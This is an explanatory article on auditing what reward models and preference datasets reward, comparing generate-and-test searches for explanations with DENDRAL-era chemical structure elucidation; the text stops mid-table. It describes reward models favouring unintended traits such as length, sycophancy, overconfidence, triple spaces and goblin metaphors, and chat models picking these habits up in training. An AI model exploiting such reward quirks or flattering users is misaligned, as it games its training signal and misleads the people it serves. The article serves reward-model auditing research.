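# Finding out what a reward model or preference dataset rewards by generating and testing explanations

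## What the audit looks for and where the method comes from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response to it and returns a number, higher for better responses. AI companies use these numbers to train the language models behind chat assistants. The reward model learns its criteria from examples of human choices rather than from an exact written definition, and stores them in millions or billions of parameters that nobody can read as a list. Auditing a reward model means finding out, in plain language, what raises its scores. One way is to propose many explanations, work out what each one predicts about the scores, and keep those whose predictions hold. Chemists have automated the same kind of search since the 1960s to find the structures of unknown molecules, so they have had much longer to learn how it goes wrong.

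### From choices to scores

The examples of human choices are preference data, in which each record holds a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that a person (or sometimes another model) preferred. As Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, the labels can only show a preference about something that differs between the two responses. If the two responses in every pair share the same view, whether secular or traditional, the labels can't show which view people prefer.

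Developers usually turn choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two responses y1 and y2,

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

Here r is the reward model's score, and sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. If y1 scores 3.0 and y2 scores 1.0, the gap is 2.0 and the formula gives an 88% chance that a person prefers y1. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the annotator chose y2, which the formula gave a 12% chance, the training step moves the two scores toward each other. The formula uses only the gap between scores, which limits what anyone can later infer from the scores themselves.

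The developer then uses the reward model to train a language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. (Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference data.) Nobody checks at this stage whether the responses deserve their scores, so whatever raises the score tends to become more common.

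The effects can be large. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) studied Skywork-V2-8B, an open-weight reward model that led a public leaderboard at the time. On requests for how-to guides, answers with a list scored on average 2.30 higher than near-identical answers without one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size raises an answer's predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to 91%. On a broad mix of prompts, the average gap was 0.02, so the preference for lists depends on what the user asked.

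### Rewards that nobody intended

A choice between two responses is weak evidence of why it was made, because the responses differ in length, tone, layout, accuracy and much else at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People would attribute the choice to Brown's small classes and liberal arts focus, not its earlier place in the alphabet. The standard Bradley–Terry model, however, treats every difference as an equally plausible cause. There are also many possible causes. When Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model name fifteen dimensions along which chat responses vary, those dimensions accounted for only about 6% of the variation in a text encoder's representation of the responses.

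Length is the standard example. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that reward models often give long responses high scores whether or not the length helps. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring which personality traits a dataset encourages, found that labels in all three of the preference datasets it compared also favored the more verbose response, and labels in two of them favored the more polite one. Longer answers are sometimes more helpful, which is part of why a reward model has trouble separating length from helpfulness.

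*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, and still found biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). It also found new biases toward the styles of particular language models and the order of answers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 response pairs scored by a different model, RM-Mistral-7B, and found possible preferences for redundant elaboration and for polished or prestigious language.

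OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors to a reward signal. OpenAI had built the signal to encourage the playful style of a "Nerdy" personality it offered users. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the Nerdy reward scored outputs with the creature words higher than outputs for the same task without them. The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, probably in part because model outputs fed back into later training data.

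By then the researchers knew which word to search for, because users had complained and a safety researcher who had encountered a few mentions of goblins had asked to add the word to the list of checks. Finding such a preference before anyone has noticed its effects is harder, because someone or something must first think of checking for goblins.

### Three questions that need different tests

"What does it reward?" can mean at least three things.

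An auditor may want to know **which undesirable attributes the reward model rewards**. An attribute is a feature, described in words, that a text either has or lacks. Wang and colleagues count an attribute as a bias if it meets two conditions: adding it raises the reward model's score on average, and a judge (here a language model that compares two responses) prefers the version without it more often than not. Their search only submits text and reads the score, so it needs no access to the model's internals. One bias they found is that Skywork-V2-8B gave answers about politics higher scores when they had triple spaces between words. A finding like this can be correct and still explain almost none of the model's scores on ordinary responses, since hardly any of them have triple spaces.

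The auditor may instead want **a short description that reproduces the model's preferences as a whole**. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, work done at OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write rubrics, or grading criteria. A judge applies each rubric to pairs of responses, and the rubric is scored by how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. For a reward model trained on the choices of a general population similar to ChatGPT users, the rubrics rewarded an "affirmative, confident tone", taking the user's premise as valid, and putting concrete deliverables ahead of accuracy. Because the score measures overall agreement, a rubric can do well and still miss every rare bias, including the one involving triple spaces.

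The third option is to ask **what the labels in a dataset favor**, with no reward model involved. An early attempt, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), took 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset and had GPT-4 check the responses for 24 features, which another language model had helped to brainstorm. Two of those features, explicit and implicit agreement with the user, were so correlated that the estimates of their separate effects may be unreliable. Movva and colleagues instead used an algorithm to find the features, then estimated how well each one predicts the labels after accounting for length. They found conflicts among the seven datasets they studied. In LMArena, a dataset of votes by users of a public chatbot-comparison site, a refusal lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, while annotators of the HH-RLHF dataset prefer responses that deflect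 unethical requests. A dataset can be given a short overall description too. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a preference dataset into a brief list of principles.

An audit of preference labels can give different results from an audit of the reward model trained on them. Sodhi and colleagues found that rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on unseen pairs after training on the reward model's judgments, against about 64% after training on the original human labels. They think the reward model smooths over noise in the labels. If so, some patterns in the labels may never reach the scores. A reward model could also pick up quirks from its base language model. *One Bias After Another* includes three Skywork models with the same training pipeline and different base models, which lets readers see how biases vary with the base.

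### DENDRAL

The method's history in chemistry starts at Stanford in 1965. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, was helping NASA design instruments to look for life on Mars and wanted a way to identify compounds that no library had catalogued. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, wanted a concrete scientific task for studying how people get from data to hypotheses. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) report in *DENDRAL* that Lederberg suggested structure elucidation, the task of working out how a molecule's atoms are connected. The program they built, DENDRAL, never went to Mars, because NASA froze the design of the Viking mission before any computer fit for space could run it.

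DENDRAL's main evidence was the mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer bombards a sample with electrons, which break its molecules into fragments, many of them electrically charged. It then sorts the charged fragments by mass and records how abundant each mass is, and this record is the spectrum. The mass of the whole molecule can reveal which atoms it contains, but not how they are arranged. *How DENDRAL was conceived and born* (Lederberg, 1987) illustrates this with ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, and methyl ether. The two are isomers, which are different molecules built from the same numbers of the same atoms. Each has two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen, so both have a mass of about 46.

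The masses of the fragments can distinguish ethanol from methyl ether. For its first class of compounds, the amino acids, DENDRAL used the crudest possible rule, which is that every bond that can break does so, one at a time. Suppose the hydrogens stay attached. Ethanol is then a chain of carbon–carbon–oxygen, and breaking the first link gives pieces of mass 15 and 31, while breaking the second gives 29 and 17. In methyl ether the oxygen sits in the middle, so either break gives 15 and 31. A piece of mass 29 would therefore count in favor of ethanol. In real molecules, atoms also move between fragments and some bonds hardly ever break, and the rule failed for other classes of compounds.

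This calculation runs from structure to spectrum. Nobody had a formula for the return trip, from spectrum to structure, and that is the reason to generate candidates and test them. Lindsay and colleagues describe three stages:

1. *Plan.* A program examines the spectrum for signs that certain groups of atoms are present or absent, and passes these on as constraints.
2. *Generate.* A second program lists every structure that the constraints allow, each exactly once.
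3. *Test.* A third program, called PREDICTOR, works out what spectrum each listed structure should give, compares it with the measured one, and ranks highly the structures that come close.

Planning saves work but cannot replace testing. Some tests make sense only for a complete structure, and others take too many resources to run on a long list.

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky had criticized this approach in 1961, writing that for any problem worthy of the name, searching through all the possibilities would be too inefficient. Lederberg replied that Minsky had chess in mind, which has something like 10^120 possible lines of play. He argued that many useful scientific problems have between a million and a trillion candidates, which a program can handle if it discards large groups of them early. DENDRAL partly supported his argument. It performed about as well as non-specialist chemists on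 the kinds of compounds its knowledge covered, but its builders described its effect on the practice of organic chemistry as "quite limited".

### How far the comparison holds

An audit proposes explanations for a reward model's scores, much as DENDRAL proposed chemical structures to explain a spectrum. Both need a forward model, which predicts the data one should see if a candidate were true. DENDRAL used PREDICTOR for this, and Sodhi and colleagues use a language model that applies a rubric.

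The audit is closer to the work of Meta-DENDRAL than to that of Heuristic DENDRAL, the system described so far. Heuristic DENDRAL inferred the structure of one compound from its spectrum. Meta-DENDRAL took many known structures and their spectra and inferred general rules about how molecules break. Feigenbaum, in a message that Lederberg reprints, recalled long arguments over what to call these two tasks. The team settled on "hypothesis formation" for explaining one spectrum and "theory formation" for inferring a set of rules from many. An auditor with thousands of scored responses is doing theory formation, looking for the rule that connects known responses to known scores. Lederberg thought Meta-DENDRAL showed real promise, but testing each new rule meant running DENDRAL again, and the computers of the time were too slow for that.

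The candidates differ too. The rules of chemical bonding allow a finite number of structures for a given set of atoms, and the DENDRAL team proved that their method generates all of them. No comparable method exists for explanations in English. Lindsay and colleagues briefly considered generating English sentences as hypotheses and saw three drawbacks. First, there are far too many sentences of fifty words or fewer. Second, the right explanation might be longer than that. Third, the obvious ways to generate sentences follow grammar, while the information that could narrow the search concerns meaning. Today's language models largely remove the third drawback, since they can read the data and propose relevant explanations. The other two remain, so an auditor has no proof that the right explanation was among the candidates.

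There may be no single right explanation of what a reward model rewards. Using their search on questions about made-up events, Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B rewards a short quotation attributed to a named official, with no citation. They then wrote a broader description by hand, covering specific and subtly false details of any kind. Responses that fit it scored 2.52 higher on average, though the judge preferred them only 16% of the time. Both descriptions are true, and the narrower may be a special case of the broader. In chemistry, by contrast, two different structures cannot both be right for one molecule. Lederberg was also drawn to chemistry partly because a program could recognize a solution by checking that the predicted spectrum matched the data. When a rubric agrees with a reward model on three pairs out of four, there is no comparable way to tell that the search is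 finished.

An auditor can get new data more easily than a chemist can. If several structures fit a spectrum, the chemist often has to go back to the laboratory for another measurement or reaction. An auditor who suspects that triple spaces raise the score can have a language model add them to a few hundred responses and then check the new scores. This requires a reward model to query. The labels in a preference dataset are fixed, and getting new ones means paying more annotators. So Movva and colleagues say only that their features correlate with people's choices, and that they cannot be sure the features cause those choices. They add that a model trained on the labels can learn a feature either way.

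## Deciding what may count as an explanation

Before proposing any explanations, an auditor has to decide what form they may take. An explanation could be a single word, a pattern that a program can check, a sentence of English or a page of grading criteria. This decision determines the candidate space, which is every explanation the search could in principle propose. If the right explanation is outside that space, later tests cannot find it.

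### How fast the possibilities multiply

Aurich and Schymanski (2026), in *Advances and perspectives in computer-assisted structure elucidation*, give the number of possible structures for molecules with two to eight carbon atoms. For most of these counts, they also give the number of those structures that a US Environmental Protection Agency database had recorded in 2017.

| Carbon atoms | Possible structures | On record |
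|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 29 | 27 |
| 4 | 116 | 38 |
| 5 | 506 | 35 |
| 6 | 2,455 | 34 |
| 7 | 12,783 | 40 |
| 8 | more than 70,000 | no count |

The counts match a narrow family of molecules whose carbon skeletons have no rings or double bonds, and in which one kind of halogen atom, such as fluorine, has replaced at least one hydrogen. Even in this family, each extra carbon soon multiplies the total by about five. One database of possible molecules with up to 17 atoms, not counting hydrogen, holds 166.4 billion structures. PubChem, one of the largest open databases of documented chemicals, had 122 million in September 2025.

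Many chemists therefore look up an unknown compound in a database, which works only if somebody has already recorded it. The alternative is to consider every structure that fits the data. Aurich and Schymanski remark that scientists are rarely satisfied with an honest count of those structures.

### Cutting the space down without losing the answer

CONGEN, the part of DENDRAL that handled molecules with rings, listed the structures that satisfied constraints the chemist typed in. The basic constraint was the molecular formula, which gives the number of atoms of each kind. The chemist could add substructures that the molecule must contain (a GOODLIST) or must not contain (a BADLIST). CONGEN also let the chemist treat a known fragment as a single atom, called a "superatom", and unpack it later.

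Lindsay and colleagues reproduce a session that starts from ten statements about an unknown molecule, the first of which gives its formula, C12H14O. Five of the carbons form a ring, and one of them is double-bonded to the oxygen. The molecule also has two pairs of double-bonded carbons outside the ring. It has no methyl groups (carbons with three hydrogens), no rings of three or four atoms, and no other double bonds. The chemist defines the ring and its oxygen as a superatom, Z, and each double-bonded pair as a superatom, V. This reduces the thirteen non-hydrogen atoms to six units: one Z, two Vs and three ordinary carbons.

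1. CONGEN joins the six units in every way that the constraints allow, and gets 18 arrangements.
2. It unpacks Z. The rest of the molecule can attach to the ring at different carbons, so one arrangement may turn into several. Other arrangements lead nowhere, because every way of unpacking them breaks a constraint. The total is now 29.
3. It unpacks the two Vs, again checking each result, and ends with 47 complete structures.

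Discarding an arrangement at step 1 reduces the work because it also discards everything the arrangement would have turned into. The chemist still has 47 candidates and wants one. They can add constraints and rerun the program or, if the list is short enough to read, pick out the likely structure using knowledge that isn't in the program.

CONGEN's fragments could not overlap, so when two measurements indicated fragments that might share atoms, the chemist had to set up each possible overlap as a separate problem. A later program, GENOA, worked through the overlaps itself. Descriptions of text often overlap too. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is both an apology and a refusal, so an auditor who lists apologies and refusals as separate attributes may count one preference twice.

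The list of 47 is guaranteed to include every structure the constraints allow, because the DENDRAL team had proved the generator complete. If a structure is missing, a constraint excluded it, and the chemist can read through the constraints to find out which one. Lindsay and colleagues write that the program prunes hypotheses for reasons stated explicitly in the constraints, "and only for those reasons". The proof covers the algorithm but not the code, so the team checked the code's output against isomer counts from an independent source and examples worked by hand.

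### When a constraint is false

The guarantee holds only relative to the constraints, so a false constraint can remove the right structure without any sign of error. The clearest record of this comes from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures how atomic nuclei in a strong magnetic field respond to radio waves. Some NMR experiments produce correlations, which are peaks that link two atoms a few bonds apart. *ACD/Structure Elucidator* (Elyashberg and Williams, 2021) is a history of the commercial program of that name, written by two people who helped to develop it. By default, the program assumes that most correlations span two or three bonds. If one of them actually spans four, the right structure violates a constraint and is excluded, but the program may still return a neat list of wrong candidates.

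No experimental method guarantees the exact distance, so the program checks before it starts whether all the correlations can be true together. The developers tried this on 50 natural products whose spectra contained at least one overlong correlation. The check missed the problem in six, five of which had only one overlong correlation. This is roughly what one would expect, because the check compares constraints with each other, and a single false constraint may agree with all the rest while pointing to the wrong molecule. After generation, an empty output or a best candidate whose predicted spectrum is far from the measured one can also signal a problem. Counting these signs as well, Elyashberg and Williams put the detection rate at 95%.

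Knowing that some constraint is false doesn't reveal which one. For this the developers built "fuzzy structure generation". The user allows m of the n correlations to be wrong. The program then takes each possible set of m correlations, lengthens or deletes them, generates structures from what remains, and pools the results. The number of sets is

C(n, m) = n! / (m! × (n − m)!)

With 60 correlations, 5 of which may be wrong, that is about 5.5 million separate searches. The contradiction check can reduce the number by showing where the false correlations must lie. For a natural product called cleospinol A, which had 76 correlations, 15 of them overlong, the check cut about 40 billion combinations to 18 million.

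The developers then tested fuzzy generation on about 100 problems and solved them all. In 53, the program had detected the overlong correlations and could also have repaired them with its simpler method, which lengthens suspect correlations by one bond. In 34, it had detected them but could not have repaired them with that method. In the other 13, it had detected nothing, and the user found the right structure by raising m one step at a time from 1. Most of these structures were already published, so the testers could recognize the right one. When the program detected nothing, a chemist working on a real unknown would have had no warning that any constraint needed relaxing and no published answer to check against.

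Some hard constraints begin as probabilities. According to Aurich and Schymanski, the program MOLGEN-MS used classifiers to estimate from a mass spectrum which substructures were probably present or absent. Once the probability passed a threshold set by the user, the program put the substructure on a good list or a bad list and from then on treated its presence or absence as certain. If ten such constraints each have an independent 95% chance of being true, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

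Leaving out doubtful constraints can also cause a search to fail. In its ordinary modes, ACD/Structure Elucidator could not solve the structures of three alkaloids from the cryptolepines, a family of plant compounds. On problems this hard, a search could run for more than 48 hours without finishing. The developers then assumed that the unknowns were cryptolepines, cut eight published members of the family into 342 fragments, and had the program build structures from those. For one of the three alkaloids, it now generated 32 structures in ten seconds and ranked the right one first. The assumption happened to be true. Chemists often use such background knowledge, and *Enhancing Efficiency of Natural Product Structure Revision* lists the origin of the sample as one source of constraints.

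### Languages for explaining a reward

In practice, the main limit on the candidate explanations is the language in which the auditor chooses to write them. An audit has no starting constraint as firm as a molecular formula. The closest equivalent is that, with preference data, the auditor can rule out any attribute that never differs between the two responses. This no longer applies when the auditor can query a reward model, because they can write new responses that do differ in that attribute.

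| Language | Example of a candidate | What it can't express | Can a search try every candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | the reply "freedom" | anything longer than a token | Yes, for one prompt at a time |
| Fixed list of attributes | assertiveness | anything not on the list | Yes |
| Patterns a program can check | more than three bullet points | most matters of meaning, topic and style | No |
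| Features from a sparse autoencoder | a feature that is active on refusals | whatever the autoencoder did not learn | Yes, for one trained autoencoder |
| Free natural language | quotes a named official without a citation | very little | No |
| Whole rubrics | confidence counts for more than accuracy | very little | No |

**Single tokens.** Language models divide text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply. There were about 128,000 replies for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for models based on Gemma. Of two reward models from the same developer, one gave its top score to "LOVE" and the other to "freedom". The first also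 gave a very high score to "sonder", a word John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own. An auditor would probably not have thought to test that word. Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, even though the question was positive.

This search is complete only for one-token replies. With a vocabulary of 128,000 there are about 16 billion two-token replies, so for longer replies Christian and colleagues switched to an optimization method that doesn't try them all. The results also depend on the prompt. On the original question the models' scores varied more among positive words than among negative ones, and a negatively worded question reversed the pattern. The search also produces only a ranking of tokens, so the researchers had to read the lists to arrive at descriptions such as a more "individualistic" picture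 of human values in the model that preferred "freedom".

An auditor can fix the list of possible explanations in advance. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) uses 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness, assertiveness and verbosity. Some came from earlier studies and others from prompting language models. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o rewrites both responses once per attribute, making the preferred one worse or the other one better. In one example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam. Making the preferred answer vaguer lowers its score, but it still wins, whereas changing it to advise copying from a friend makes it lose. Over many pairs, the auditor can count how often changing each attribute reverses the reward model's preference, and can compare reward models on the same 15 counts.

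The list has no entry for bullet points or triple spaces, so this method could not have named either of those biases, which Wang and colleagues found in Skywork-V2-8B. Jiang and colleagues describe the list as a starting point for simple conversations and expect users to adapt it. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting existing reward models, still uses a fixed list of seven attributes. Its designers chose them because earlier studies had implicated length, formatting, confidence, agreement and similar surface features. That seems reasonable for correcting known biases, but it won't find new ones. Chemistry software has had the same limitation. The first version of ACD/Structure Elucidator assembled molecules from a library of fragments and solved 90% of 220 problems, most of which came from textbooks and spectrum collections. It failed when the library had no match for some large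 part of the molecule.

**Features from a sparse autoencoder.** A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to describe each text by a few active features out of a large set. Movva and colleagues used one to find attributes in preference data. This gives the auditor a list of testable features without anyone having to write it, but a person or model still has to put each feature into words. The auditor also can't test an attribute that the network never learned, just as they couldn't test one missing from a written list.

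**Free natural language.** Wang and colleagues search free descriptions by proposing and revising them in rounds. *RewardExplainer* argues that such descriptions make it easier to write test cases, because they are more concrete than "length" or "confidence" and state a direction. However, nobody can list all the possible descriptions, and a candidate's meaning is less certain because a person or a language model has to judge whether each response fits it.

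**Whole rubrics.** Sodhi and colleagues train a model to write rubrics, which can combine several criteria and rank them by importance. This greatly increases the number of possible explanations. There are about 75 million ways to choose five criteria from a list of 100, not counting differences in order or wording.

### Patterns that a program can check

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) try to keep some of the freedom of natural language without its vagueness. Their pipeline looks for patterns in text that correlate with a label but are irrelevant to the task. GPT-4o reads the examples in batches, without their labels, and proposes up to five patterns per batch. For each pattern, it writes a description and a one-line Python expression that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether the text has more than 300 words. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that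 the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites any code that doesn't.

The pipeline then merges near-duplicates, runs the remaining expressions on every example, and tests whether each pattern occurs with a label more often than expected by chance. A pattern must pass this test on one part of the data and again on a held-out part. In a run on pairs of sentences labeled for whether one follows from the other, 625 proposals yielded 172 distinct working patterns, and the pipeline kept the best ten.

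Writing a candidate explanation as code defines exactly what it means. Ravuru and Srivastava asked language models to judge whether simple patterns were present, and compared their answers with the code's output. Qwen3-32B, the best of the three models they tried, agreed with the code 93.9% of the time, but only 84.8% of the time on patterns that combined conditions or involved a negation. Stronger models would probably do better, but for a description like "polished language" there is no code to check their answers against.

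They also tested whether a richer language reveals more, using a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity. Human annotators had marked which comments mentioned any of eight identity groups, since classifiers tend to treat such mentions as toxic. The ten single words most strongly associated with the labels were all insults. Without access to the annotators' marks, the pipeline's ten patterns picked out six of the eight groups, all except *male* and *female*. When the researchers used the patterns to retrain a classifier, its accuracy on the worst-served group rose to 71.8%, against 68.2% for single words that had passed the same statistical tests. With a different retraining method, the single words did better, at 69.3% against 66.0%. Patterns in the richer language therefore captured things that single words could not express, but using them did not always produce a better classifier.

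The discovery part of the pipeline also ran on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that records which responses a good reward model should prefer. Results differed greatly across its six subsets. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of the stated outcome for responses with the pattern, divided by the odds for responses without it. A value of 1 means no association.

| Subset | Significant patterns | Example | Outcome | Odds ratio |
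|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | more than 300 words | rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | 61 | apologetic language | chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | section headers | chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | 195 | names of Harry Potter houses | chosen | 3.6 |
| Precise_IF | 0 of 95 | none | none | none |

Ravuru and Srivastava present these patterns as a recovery of known reward-model biases, but their test did not involve a reward model. The patterns show how the benchmark's chosen and rejected responses differ, and a reward model might not respond to the same differences.

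Some of the patterns may not be biases. The highest odds ratio, 161, is for a refusal phrase in reply to a request for personal information, and refusing such a request may well be right. An expression that matches the words "I'm sorry" will match both justified and needless refusals. The seven strongest patterns favoring the chosen response in the Safety subset all involve apologies, refusals or negation words, so they probably amount to one or two preferences. Ravuru and Srivastava themselves say that the Harry Potter pattern reflects the topics of particular questions.

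In Precise_IF, none of the 95 candidates survived. Ravuru and Srivastava write that they can't tell whether this subset has no surface signal or has one that their expressions can't capture. The name stands for precise instruction following, which suggests how the second could happen. If the better response is the one that obeys an instruction, and the instruction changes from prompt to prompt, then no fixed pattern will separate good responses from bad. A third possibility is that the right pattern was easy to write in code, but the language model that proposed the 95 candidates may never have produced it, since the number of possible Python expressions is unlimited. An empty list from CONGEN would not leave a chemist with this doubt, because CONGEN generates every structure that fits the constraints.

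### What the auditor has to write down

A report that an audit found nothing is hard to use unless it also states what the audit could have found. Auditors should record at least four choices.

The set of prompts affects which explanations an audit can find. For example, Skywork-V2-8B's preference for lists depends on the request, so an audit that used only a broad mix of prompts could have missed it.

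The auditor also has to say which attributes the search excluded, including those that a filter removed along the way. Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline instructs GPT-4o to exclude anything essential to the task. An optional filter then drops any pattern found in more than 90% of the examples with a given label, on the assumption that such a common pattern is part of the label's definition. That makes sense for their purpose, but in an audit of a reward model, the same filter could remove a verbal habit that appears in nearly every preferred response, which the auditor would want to know about. Wang and colleagues' definition of bias also excludes any rewarded attribute that their judge favors.

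The permitted size of an edit also limits which explanations can be considered, though it looks like a detail of testing. Jiang and colleagues keep edits small by having the language model pick out the words relevant to an attribute and then rewrite around those words. They measure the size of an edit by the number of words changed and by the change in meaning according to a text encoder. Small edits make it easier to identify what caused a change in score. But some attributes, such as the order in which a response makes its argument, can only be changed by rewriting the whole text, so a strict limit excludes them even if they are on the list of attributes to test. Ravuru and Srivastava ask the model for minimal edits but tell it to remove the pattern completely, even if that makes the edit somewhat larger.

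Finally, the record should show which constraints are hard (they remove a candidate) and which are soft (they only lower its rank). "The explanation must be about style" is hard if the generator never proposes anything else. An auditor who doubts a hard constraint can repeat the search without it, an idea borrowed from fuzzy generation. With ten hard constraints, dropping each in turn takes ten extra searches, and dropping every pair takes another 45. No generator proposes every possible English explanation, so a candidate that appears only in one of these reruns may have appeared by chance rather than because the constraint was dropped. To check, the auditor can add the candidate to the original list by hand and see whether it passes the same tests.

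## Generating the candidates

After the auditor fixes the candidate space, a generator proposes candidates from it. CONGEN could list them all, but there are usually far more general rules, whether about molecules or rewards, than anyone can test, so a generator of such rules has to search selectively. If it never proposes the right candidate, the result is a coverage failure.

### Rules from spectra

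Heuristic DENDRAL needed rules about how each class of compounds breaks apart, and a chemist who knew both the compounds and the program took weeks or months to write them. Meta-DENDRAL derived such rules from data. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Organic Chemistry* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1980) describes its use on a family of steroids with a skeleton of 19 carbon atoms. Nearly all of them have one oxygen atom, attached at different places. The team ran three programs in sequence on 13 of these molecules, whose structures and spectra were known.

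**INTSUM** collects the evidence. The chemist supplies the skeleton and some limits on how it may break, for example at most two bonds at a time and no double bonds. These limits left 36 ways to split the skeleton. For each important peak in each spectrum, INTSUM lists every split that would produce a fragment with the right atoms. In one of the steroids, the peak at mass 259 is the whole molecule minus a methyl group. The skeleton has two methyl groups, so INTSUM lists the loss of either one. The limits left about a third of that spectrum's total signal unexplained. A chemist who finds this too much can loosen the limits and run the program again.

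**RULEGEN** turns these splits, which refer to numbered bonds in one skeleton, into general rules. It starts from the most general rule possible, that any bond breaks, and adds one detail at a time. A detail can be an atom's type, its number of neighbors (not counting hydrogen) or its number of double bonds. The starting rule has 12 such refinements, each of which has refinements of its own. RULEGEN keeps a refined rule only if it meets three conditions:

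1. It predicts fewer fragments per molecule than its parent.
2. It predicts fragments for at least half of the molecules.
3. It covers as many molecules as its parent did, unless the parent was too general (more than two fragments for some molecule, or more than 1.5 on average).

When none of a rule's refinements passes, RULEGEN outputs the rule itself. It produced 12 rules for the steroids.

RULEGEN considers only rules that some peak supports, which saves a great deal of work. But it ignores false predictions, because counting them for every candidate would have cost too much. **RULEMOD** counts them afterwards, on the much shorter list of rules that RULEGEN outputs, and gives each rule a score:

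Score = I × (P + U − 2N)

P is the number of times the spectra support the rule, and U is the number of times it explains a peak that no other rule explains. N is the number of times it predicts a fragment that the spectrum doesn't show, and I is the average intensity of the supporting peaks. A rule with P = 10, U = 4 and I = 2 scores 16 if N = 3 and 0 if N = 7.

RULEMOD selects the rule with the best score, sets aside the peaks that rule explains, and scores the other rules again, so a rule gets no credit for peaks that a better rule already explains. It then merges similar rules, adds details that remove false predictions without losing correct ones, and drops unnecessary details. After a final round of selection, a set of 25 to 100 rules has typically shrunk to between 8 and 12, which cover almost the same data with fewer false predictions.

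With Meta-DENDRAL, preparing for a new class of compounds took a few days. Lindsay and colleagues acknowledge that RULEGEN never considers some rules. It can't reach a good rule if every path to it runs through a rule that failed the three conditions, and it discards any rule that applies to fewer than half of the molecules. In an audit, the same threshold would discard any bias that affects fewer than half of the responses. But because the conditions are explicit, a chemist can work out by hand where the program dropped a particular rule.

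### A search led by a language model

A language model can propose explanations without a fixed list of details to add. Wang and colleagues mention several earlier systems that work this way. Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a system named HypoGeniC to generate hypotheses about what makes tweets popular. VibeCheck, by Dunlap and colleagues (2024), finds differences in style between language models. Zhong and colleagues (2024) added a training algorithm that refines the first descriptions, and used it for tasks such as tracking changes in how people use language models.

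Wang and colleagues (ICML 2026) apply the idea to reward models. They run a separate search for each of 20 topics, such as how-to guides or requests to affirm a conspiracy theory.

1. *Sample.* A language model brainstorms situations in which the topic might come up, and another writes user prompts for each one. Six open models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, then answer the prompts.
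2. *Score.* The reward model scores every answer.
3. *Propose.* A language model reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and names a fixed number of attributes that seem to go with the score. Over many prompts this gives about 256 proposals.
4. *Cluster.* A language model groups proposals that mean the same thing, and one from each group goes forward, for a starting population of 64. Wang and colleagues found that at this scale a language model did the grouping more accurately than a comparison of text embeddings.
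5. *Test.* Each attribute gets two numbers from a batch of prompts: how much adding it changes the reward on average, and how often the judge prefers the version that has it.
6. *Select.* The search keeps the 16 attributes nearest the Pareto frontier.
7. *Mutate.* A language model writes four variations of each survivor. The variations join their parents, and all of them go back to step 5 with a new batch of prompts.

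After five rounds of testing, ten attributes remain and go on to a stricter test on new data.

The search uses a Pareto frontier to choose attributes by two criteria: how much they raise the reward, and how rarely the judge prefers them. An attribute is on the frontier if no other attribute is better on both. Suppose attribute A raises the reward by 2.0 and the judge prefers it 45% of the time, while B raises the reward by 0.5 and the judge prefers it 5% of the time. Neither is better on both criteria, so both are on the frontier. Attribute C, with 0.4 and 30%, is worse than B on both, so it isn't. The search selects the whole frontier, then finds the frontier of the remaining attributes, and repeats this until it has 16. This avoids having to decide how much weight to give each criterion.

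The instructions in step 3 don't mention that the purpose is to find biases in a reward model. Wang and colleagues thought that telling the language model this might lead it to repeat biases already described in its training data, which would make its proposals less varied. They also reversed the scores before showing them, so the answers that the reward model had scored highest appeared with the lowest scores, and the instructions asked for features that were more common in low-scoring answers. They did this to get the language model to look for faults, since the search is for faults that earn a high reward. An auditor who wants to know everything a reward model rewards, good or bad, would have less reason to reverse the scores.

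### How the search got to triple spaces

The finding that Skywork-V2-8B rewards triple spaces in answers about politics came out of four generations of attributes.

| Generation | Attribute | Average change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
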